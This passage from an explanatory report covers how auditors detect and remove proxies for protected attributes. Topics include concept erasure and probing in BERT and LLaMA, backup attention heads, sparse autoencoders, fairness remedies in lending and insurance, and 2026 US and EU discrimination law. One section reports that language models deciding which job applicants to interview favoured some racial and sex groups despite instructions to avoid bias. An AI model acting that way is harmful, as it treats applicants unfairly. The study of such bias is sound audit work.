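| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| Saillenfest and Lemberger, keeping 150 directions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Saillenfest and Lemberger, keeping 50 directions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Simai and colleagues | about 56% | about 74% |

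Simai and colleagues prove that their approach erases gender completely under ideal conditions, including perfect reconstruction of the activations and gender being independent of everything else in them. Biographies don't meet the second condition, because men and women are unevenly spread across professions. The loss of accuracy also doesn't measure how much the profession classifier relied on gender. With 50 directions instead of 150, gender became only slightly harder to predict, but the classifier lost another 11 points, so the erasure must have removed a lot of other information.

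### Results of amnesic probing

Elazar and colleagues tested a model by erasing information from it, a method they call amnesic probing. They used INLP to erase six grammatical properties from BERT's last layer, then measured how often the model still predicted the right word. Because any damage to the activations might reduce accuracy, they also removed the same number of random directions as a control. The words were visible to the model in this test, and before any removal it predicted about 94% of them correctly.

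| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after random removal | Word accuracy after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to other words | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
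| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Probes could accurately predict where phrases start and end, but erasing these properties did not reduce BERT's accuracy. BERT encoded them in its last layer without using them there. Across the six properties, a probe's accuracy was almost useless for predicting how much erasing a property would affect BERT's accuracy.

Elazar and colleagues conclude that grammatical relations are important to BERT, but their control makes this doubtful. They removed 738 directions from layers with 768 activations, which leaves very little. Word accuracy fell by 87 points, but it fell by 82 when they removed random directions instead. The evidence on parts of speech is much stronger. Erasing the broad categories lowered accuracy by 28 points more than removing random directions did. When they gave the model the correct categories as an extra input and retrained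 the part that reads them, accuracy recovered fully, so the damage came mainly from losing the part-of-speech information.

Erasing a property in one layer doesn't always keep it out of later ones. In one experiment, erasing the broad part of speech from any of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of probes on later layers by only 6 to 13 points. The erasure method, INLP, had removed what a linear probe could read, but the later layers rebuilt the property from what remained. An auditor who erases a protected attribute at one early layer could therefore see no change in the model's decisions even if the model depends on that attribute.

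The choice of eraser affects the result too. Belrose and colleagues repeated the BERT experiment with 18 parts of speech. INLP removed 360 directions and LEACE only 17. Erasing did the most damage at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE. They then used LEACE at every layer of larger language models, fitting each erasure after applying the previous ones. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing random directions had no effect. An older linear method raised the error to 3.24, which would have exaggerated the model's dependence on parts of speech.

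### Backup components

A network can also have redundant parts. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the name that appears only once. They traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. A set of heads that carries out a task is called a circuit.

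Three of the heads, the name movers, did most of the copying of the right name to the output. Yet when the researchers disabled all three, the model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5%. Other heads, which the researchers called backup name movers, had contributed little before but now copied the name instead. In the lender's case, x2 replaces x1 only after retraining, whereas these heads took over immediately, with no change to the weights. Someone who disabled the name movers and looked only at the output would have concluded that they hardly mattered.

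Because of such backups, a circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour and still be incomplete. Let F measure how well a set of components performs the task, let M be the whole model and C the circuit. Wang and colleagues call C faithful if F(C) is close to F(M). For C to be complete, the two must also remain close after removing any set K of the circuit's components from both:

F(C without K) ≈ F(M without K), for every K in C.

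A circuit with the three name movers but no backups can be faithful. However, removing the name movers from both the model and the circuit breaks only the circuit. The smallest faithful circuit is like the minimal-optimal set, and the complete circuit is like the all-relevant set. The test for whether a component belongs resembles weak relevance, because a component qualifies if it makes a difference after some set of others is removed, as the backups do once the name movers are gone.

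A circuit with 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so the researchers tested samples and searched for the subsets most likely to reveal a difference between the circuit and the model. The search found subsets on which the two behaved quite differently, so even this closely studied circuit was incomplete.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation after disabling whole attention layers in a larger language model. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found it in several families of models, though the repair was incomplete and varied from text to text. Besides backup heads, some of the repair comes from the way language models rescale their activations just before the output, which can enlarge the other contributions when one disappears. Rushing and Nanda found that this rescaling alone could make up for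 as much as 30% of a head's direct effect.

### Sparse autoencoders as a catalogue

Probes and erasure require the auditor to name a concept first. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to list the concepts without naming them in advance. A network can represent more concepts than it has activations, so each activation takes part in many unrelated concepts. Sparse autoencoders address this problem.

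A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + f1·d1 + f2·d2 + … + fm·dm.

Each direction di belongs to one dictionary entry. Entries are usually called features, but they are not inputs of the model. The number fi is how strongly the entry is active on a given text, and it is zero for most entries. Training rewards an accurate sum and penalises using many entries at once. Researchers then label an entry by looking at the texts that activate it most. If the dictionary had exactly one entry for each concept the network represents, it would be the list the auditor needs. Real dictionaries fall short of this in several ways.

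A single entry in a small dictionary can split into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, so the length of the list depends on a size the researcher chose. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, also found entries in larger dictionaries that represented information missing from smaller ones.

Another is absorption, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues described in *A is for Absorption*. A general entry fails to activate on certain cases because a more specific entry activates instead. For example, an entry for women might be inactive on the word "actress" if the dictionary has a separate entry for actresses. An auditor who removed the entry for women would leave that case untouched.

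The sum also leaves out part of the activations. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 16 million entries on GPT-4. When they replaced the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, its predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found that Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but a dictionary of 34 million entries included only about 60% of them.

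Finally, dictionaries contain duplicates. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined more than 600 sparse autoencoders and counted two entries as duplicates if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. In the median autoencoder, the quarter of entries that accounted for most of the activity had 1.64 times as many duplicates as average. In autoencoders of the standard design, 26% of the ten most dominant entries had a duplicate within that quarter.

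These duplicates can be hard to spot because they may be active on different texts. In one dictionary for a small language model, an entry for "the" was active 316 times in a sample and an entry for possessives such as "his" 57 times, but they were active together only 7 times. Their directions still had a similarity of 0.74, and adding either one to the model's activations made the same word more likely in most of the 18 prompts tested. Zhang and Wang call this sharding. Among pairs of entries with similar directions, 21.5% were active in largely separate places. If a dictionary split gender this way, one entry might be active in texts about nurses and another in texts about engineers, and the label on either could mention only the profession.

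An auditor also can't rely on descriptions of the entries to find all those related to gender. Zhang and Wang asked a language model to rank three texts by how strongly they would activate an entry, using only the entry's description. It got the order right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of entries and 64.1% for the rest. Guessing would be right about 17% of the time, so the descriptions are informative but imperfect.

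### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tested whether such a dictionary could remove a shortcut. They trained a classifier using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could fit the training data equally well by learning either gender or profession.

Researchers found the dictionary entries that most affected the classifier's decisions, read the texts that activated each one, and removed the entries that seemed to concern gender rather than profession. They then tested the classifier on biographies in which gender and profession were unrelated.

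| Classifier | Accuracy for profession | Agreement with gender |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 87% |
| After removing the gender entries | 88% | 54% |
| After also retraining on the same skewed data | 93% | 52% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93% | 49% |

The original classifier mostly predicted gender. Removing the entries almost eliminated this dependence, and the researchers chose them without needing balanced data. This is the best evidence that an incomplete dictionary can be useful. However, the shortcut was as strong as it could be, the researchers already knew what it was, and the main experiment used a very small language model. A weaker proxy, spread over entries with misleading labels, would be harder to find.

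Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned the experiment into an automatic benchmark with more pairs of professions. It chooses the entries by their effect on a probe for the unwanted concept, and gives the score

(accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy).

For the experiment above, this would be (88 − 62) / (93 − 62), or about 0.84. *SAEBench* (2025) adopted the test as one of eight measures. It found that autoencoders with better scores for accuracy and sparsity weren't reliably better at practical tasks, and that a design with nested dictionaries separated concepts better than those scores suggested. Both benchmarks need labels for the unwanted concept, so they measure how cleanly a dictionary can remove a known proxy, not how well it reveals an unknown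 one. Marks and Rager worked on both benchmarks, so neither is fully independent of the original study.

### Erasing race and sex in hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, applied erasure to whole language models. They asked commercial and open models to decide which job applicants to interview. In simple tests, telling the models to avoid bias seemed to work. But when they added realistic details such as a company's name, a description of its culture and a limit on how many candidates to accept, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups despite such instructions.

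They then used a simple artificial dataset to find directions in the models' activations that corresponded to race and sex. While a model read an application, they set its activations along these directions to the same fixed value for every applicant. The differences in interview rates fell to less than 1% in most cases and never exceeded 2.5%, while the models performed about as well as before. This worked on the realistic applications even though the directions came from much simpler texts.

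The result is good evidence that the models used these directions. A probe could have shown only that race and sex were present in the activations. The intervention also has an advantage over a list of suspicious words, because a name, a college and a women's football club can all affect activations along the same direction. Still, a difference in average rates can be close to zero even when individual decisions change, if the changes cancel out. The intervention also covered only the attributes the researchers chose in advance, and it requires access to activations, which companies with closed models don't usually give.

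### The case for and against relying on these tools

Supporters can argue that an auditor doesn't need a perfect catalogue. If erasing a protected attribute changes a model's decisions much more than removing random directions does, the auditor has evidence that the model uses the attribute, without identifying every word or pixel that carries it. Dictionaries can also suggest concepts that nobody had thought to test. In the profession experiment, a person reading the entries could have noticed the gender shortcut without suspecting it beforehand.

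The main objection to erasure is that a negative result proves very little. Decisions can stay the same after erasure because the model never used the attribute, because later layers rebuilt it, or because a backup component took over. A positive result can also mislead, since erasure can remove other information that correlates with the attribute. The activations left after erasure may also be unlike any the model normally produces, and the same objection applies to records that cannot occur. Erasing random directions only partly controls for this.

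Dictionaries may not be the best tool when the auditor already has labels. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that probes built on dictionary entries gave no consistent advantage over ordinary probes. Dictionaries are therefore useful to an audit mostly for suggesting candidates. An auditor can test a candidate on the unmodified model by editing the text, which avoids artificial activations and gives evidence about the system that people actually face. If the edit and the erasure both change the decisions, together they are much stronger evidence than either result alone. If neither does, the auditor has ruled out some ways the model could use that concept, but has learned nothing about concepts missing from the dictionary.

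## What should follow when a proxy is found

When an auditor shows that a model uses a proxy, the lender's simplest remedy is to delete the column and retrain. Whether that works depends on which other columns carry the same information.

### Why deleting one proxy may change nothing

In the earlier example, repayment equals the neighbourhood score (variance 4) plus random error (variance 2). The table has two copies of the score, x1 and x2, and a language score equal to the neighbourhood score plus noise (variance 1). Suppose the protected group's neighbourhood score is 3 points lower on average, and the noise is unrelated to the group. The best linear models are then as follows.

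| Columns left in the table | Model after retraining | Squared error | Average gap between the groups' predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2 and language | x1, x2 or a mixture | 2 | 3 |
| x2 and language | x2 | 2 | 3 |
| language | 0.8 × language, plus a constant | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| none | the same prediction for everyone | 6 | 0 |

Deleting x1 alone has no effect on anyone. Deleting both copies raises the error by 40% but closes only a fifth of the gap, because the model then relies on language instead. Deleting language as well closes the gap, but the model can no longer distinguish between applicants.

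For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how US lenders test for discrimination. Most described their main remedy as "drop-one" analysis, in which the lender removes one feature at a time and retrains the model. In the table above, dropping any single column leaves the gap at 3, so the analysis would identify none of them. Several participants said the method no longer works for complex models. A list of all the redundant inputs would at least show the lender which columns to drop together.

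### Adjusting a feature instead of removing it

Sharma proposes changing a proxy so that it reveals less about the group but still helps predict the outcome. For example, the length of an applicant's credit history can be a proxy for age. A lender could cap it at some number of years, so that very long histories no longer identify older applicants.

The general method learns a correction for each record from the columns that pass Sharma's proxy test. If xp is the proxy and Xo stands for those other columns, the adjusted feature is

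x_adj = xp + g(Xo).

Training chooses the function g to minimise

M² + λ · (average of g(Xo)²),

where M is a smoothed version of the highest share of group members in any region of the adjusted feature. The second term keeps the corrections small, and a lower λ allows larger ones. The lender then trains its model on Xo and x_adj. It needs to know group membership to run the test and train g, but not to score a new applicant.

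Sharma tried this on the Californian census data mentioned earlier, where the test flags education as a proxy for one racial group if the standard of evidence is low. The model predicted who earns more than $50,000, and removing the education column reduced its AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. A neural network learned the adjustments below.

| Version of the education column | Highest group share in any region | Accuracy gain over removal, compared with the original column |
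|---|---|---|
| Original | 29% | 100% |
| Random noise added | 26% | 11% |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.2 | 24% | 89% |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.05 | 16% | 77% |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.001 | 14% | 51% |
| Removed | 11% | 0% |

Adjustment works better than adding noise, but it relies on group information that remains in the other columns. In the two-schools example, neither the building nor the period is a proxy on its own, so both stay in the table. If another column averages 6 for men and 4 for women, g can infer each person's sex from building and period and add 2 to every woman's value, which gives both sexes the same average. A flexible model that receives all three columns can also infer sex from building and period, subtract the 2 from every woman's value, and recover the original column.

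The same is true of any g, because g depends only on columns that the model also receives. The adjusted table as a whole therefore reveals as much about the group as the original, and some of the accuracy the adjusted feature keeps may come from models partly undoing the correction. Sharma acknowledges that the method reduces only what a single feature reveals. If the other columns contain no group information, g has no information on which to base the correction. This would be the lender's situation if the test flagged x1, x2 and language and if income were unrelated to the group.

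### Averaging out the protected attribute

Another remedy is to use the protected attribute during training so that no other column has to stand in for it. Pope and Sydnor proposed this for regression models in 2011, and Lindholm and colleagues later developed a version for insurance. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) and *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) set out three prices for a customer with features x, where Y is the cost of claims and D is group membership.

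- The best-estimate price, μ(x, d) = E[Y | X = x, D = d], uses the group directly.
- The unawareness price, E[Y | X = x], leaves the group out. It equals Σ μ(x, d)·P(d | x), so it still depends on how likely someone with features x is to belong to each group.
- The discrimination-free price, Σ μ(x, d)·P*(d), gives the groups the same weights for every customer. P*(d) is usually each group's share of all customers.

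Suppose half of an insurer's customers live in low-scoring neighbourhoods and half in high-scoring ones. The protected group makes up 90% of customers in low-scoring neighbourhoods and 10% in high-scoring ones. Members of the group cost the insurer $40 more than non-members in both kinds of neighbourhood, and living in a low-scoring neighbourhood adds $10 to any customer's cost.

| Neighbourhood | Best estimate, member | Best estimate, non-member | Unawareness price | Discrimination-free price |
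|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-scoring | $130 | $90 | 0.9 × 130 + 0.1 × 90 = $126 | 0.5 × 130 + 0.5 × 90 = $110 |
| High-scoring | $120 | $80 | 0.1 × 120 + 0.9 × 80 = $84 | 0.5 × 120 + 0.5 × 80 = $100 |
| Difference | $10 | $10 | $42 | $10 |

Without the group column, the neighbourhood's weight rises from $10 to $42, because the neighbourhood also predicts who is a member. A linear regression gives the same figure. If b is the neighbourhood's own effect, c the group's effect, and both columns are coded 0 and 1, the neighbourhood's weight in a model without the group is

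b + c·Cov(X, D)/Var(X) = 10 + 40 × 0.2/0.25 = 42.

The borrowed weight is $32, and averaging removes all of it. The insurer doesn't need a complete list of proxies for this, because the group column is already in the model and no other column has to stand in for it. Copies of the neighbourhood score might still split its own $10 in any proportion, but that would not change the price.

Averaging does not equalise what the groups pay. In the example, members pay $109 on average and others pay $101, because more members live in low-scoring neighbourhoods. If knowing the group does not improve prediction beyond the other features, the discrimination-free price equals the unawareness price, so the remedy changes nothing. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) shows that the price in such a model can fail all three of the most popular tests of group fairness.

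The prices may also fail to cover the insurer's costs. Suppose membership adds $40 to a customer's claims only in low-scoring neighbourhoods, and everyone in high-scoring ones costs $80. Claims then average $103 per customer, but the discrimination-free prices of $110 and $80 average $95. The insurer could choose other weights, but here the weights that cover the costs produce the unawareness price of $126 again. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) proposes an alternative price. In its example with men and women, this price rises with a customer's riskiness until it exceeds the best estimate for men, the riskier group.

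The method also needs enough members and non-members with similar features. If every customer in low-scoring neighbourhoods were a member, the data would include no costs for non-members there, and the model would have to extrapolate.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Lenders can also train many models and choose one that predicts about as well but has a smaller gap between groups, which US lenders call a less discriminatory alternative. A large Rashomon set doesn't guarantee a useful choice, though. Models A, B and C are equally accurate and make identical decisions about real applicants, so choosing among them wouldn't change any applicant's outcome. The search has to include models that rely on different information.

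A common measure of disparity is the adverse impact ratio, the protected group's approval rate divided by everyone else's. Suppose the current model approves 48% of the protected group and 80% of others, a ratio of 0.6. An alternative model that relies less on neighbourhood and more on employment history approves 62% and 76%, a ratio of about 0.82, and its accuracy is one percentage point lower. As Yeom and colleagues note, a guideline that US employment regulators adopted in 1978 sets the lowest acceptable ratio at 0.8, so the alternative would meet it.

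Whether a lender would adopt that model depends on how much accuracy it is willing to lose. Black and colleagues found that a few firms train thousands of candidate models and pick the fairest one within 1% or 2% of the best performance. Others accept no loss. One participant had heard modellers argue that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful. Another objected that firms let a deployed model deteriorate by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it, but refuse a similar loss to reduce a disparity. The business side usually makes the final decision and can reject the fair-lending team's advice.

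Many firms also keep demographic data away from the people who build the models. An engineer said that modellers were sometimes told to change a model without seeing the analysis that showed why. One bank gives its modellers an automatic estimate of bias but limits how often they can run it, because they could otherwise use it to reconstruct the demographic data. Some firms avoid the problem by training models without demographic data and using the data only to compare the finished candidates. Averaging out the protected attribute, by contrast, requires the model itself to learn from that attribute, which many lenders believe the law forbids. Black and colleagues disagree, but the belief alone is enough to keep firms using drop-one analysis.

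### How lenders screen features, and which proxies they accept

The lenders in the study usually review features before they test the whole model. Reviewers ask whether each feature has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness and whether it correlates highly with a protected attribute. Many firms then keep coloured lists. Red features are banned, yellow ones need further analysis, and green ones have a clear and defensible relationship to credit. Lenders run full disparity tests mainly on high-risk models, such as those that approve or price loans.

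This kind of review can catch x1 and x2 if it includes both columns. It can miss the two-schools pair, and a coloured list does not record which features can replace each other. An engineer said that firms tested mostly for race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that, although the law protects other characteristics. These findings may make the industry look better than it is, because participants had reasons to present their firms well and none came from smaller institutions.

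Credit scores are the clearest case of a proxy that lenders accept. Scores differ between racial groups, but lenders defend using them because they predict default. One firm compares a model's predicted default rates for each group with past rates, and considers the model low-risk if it does not widen the gap between groups. Another firm often skips statistical tests if the inputs are ordinary credit data. Critics can reply that past discrimination may have affected default rates, and that a model that accurately reproduces those rates would then perpetuate the discrimination.

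Prince and Schwarcz, whose definition Weerts and colleagues discuss, call it proxy discrimination when a feature's power to predict the outcome comes from the protected attribute. For example, a health insurer might use membership of a Huntington's disease support group to predict costs, because members are likely to have the gene that causes the disease. They would not apply the term to a hiring program that uses vocabulary as a sign of education, even if religious applicants did worse because education also affects religious belief. In the insurance example above, the neighbourhood's borrowed $32 would count as proxy discrimination, but its own $10 would not. A regression can separate the two amounts only if it includes everything else that links neighbourhood, group and cost. Sharma objects to a similar definition from the Federal Reserve because the same feature could be a proxy when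 predicting one outcome but not another.

Yeom and colleagues let the auditor exempt an input whose use the lender can justify. Their search through the components of a linear model ignores proxies based on that input and reports the strongest one that remains. In one of their two policing datasets, the strongest remaining proxy was much weaker than the strongest overall, so most of the proxy use came from a single input. Someone still has to decide whether that input deserves an exemption. When columns are redundant, the exemption should apply to the information they share rather than to a particular column. For example, if neighbourhood is a justified ground for a decision and both x1 and x2 encode it, the exemption should cover its use through either column.

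### The law in late 2026

US law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment is basing a decision on a protected attribute, while disparate impact is using a neutral-looking practice that harms a protected group without sufficient justification. Weerts and colleagues note that US courts limit disparate treatment to intentional discrimination and explicit classification by a protected attribute. Most scholars therefore assume that a lender avoids disparate treatment by leaving the attribute out of the model, unless the lender deliberately chose other columns to disadvantage the group. Disparate impact depends on the decisions' effect, so it covers a lender that never knew x2 was a proxy.

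The two federal statutes that matter most for lenders are the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which covers all credit, and the Fair Housing Act, which covers housing, including mortgages. In April 2026 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) changed the regulation that implements ECOA. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* describes the changes as "clarifying the obligations imposed by the statute". According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the new text states that ECOA does not provide for disparate-impact liability and took effect on July 21, 2026. The CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and was looking instead for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

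The rule is still disputed. Black and colleagues point out that courts have consistently read ECOA itself as prohibiting disparate impact. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in May 2026 to overturn the rule. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* warns lenders that disparate-impact liability also remains under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. A mortgage lender can therefore still be liable for the effect of a neighbourhood score. A credit-card lender's liability may depend on its state and on how the courts read ECOA.

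The change may also discourage lenders from looking for proxies. Participants in the study by Black and colleagues said their main reason for testing was fear of regulators, more than of private lawsuits. One lawyer added that testing when the law doesn't require it could increase a firm's legal risk.

Colorado's SB 26-189, signed in May 2026, narrows the state's rules on automated decisions. It replaces the 2024 AI Act and drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). From January 2027 it will require documentation, disclosure and certain consumer rights when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). A legal challenge by xAI could delay it. Colorado's 2021 insurance law, SB 21-169, addresses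 proxies more directly. It defined unfair discrimination to include using outside consumer data that correlates with a protected attribute and leads to disproportionately bad outcomes for the protected group, beyond what the insurance risk justifies.

EU law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination requires no intent and allows very few justifications. In the *Dekker* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a decision based on pregnancy was direct sex discrimination because pregnancy is inextricably linked to sex. Weerts and colleagues argue that a model discriminates directly if it contains a proxy with such a link and treats someone worse because of it. The court has not adopted this test, which is their reading of the cases, and they warn that a model can discriminate directly without meeting it. A neighbourhood score that merely correlates with ethnicity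 would more likely fall under indirect discrimination, which depends on effect and allows a proportionate justification.

Once Article 10 of the EU's AI Act applies to them, providers of high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring, will have to examine their training data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and take measures against those biases. A list of columns with proxy capacity would help with that examination, but Article 10 does not itself ban proxies.

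| Rule | Capacity, use or effect | Room for justification |
|---|---|---|
| US disparate treatment | use, with intent or explicit classification | little |
| US disparate impact | effect | yes, a legitimate business need |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | none of these; it applies when a tool materially influences a decision | not applicable |
| Colorado SB 21-169 (insurance) | capacity, use and effect | yes, if the insurance risk explains the outcome |
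| EU direct discrimination, as Weerts and colleagues read it | capacity and use | very little |
| EU indirect discrimination | effect | yes, if proportionate |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | bias in the data, which can include capacity | not applicable |
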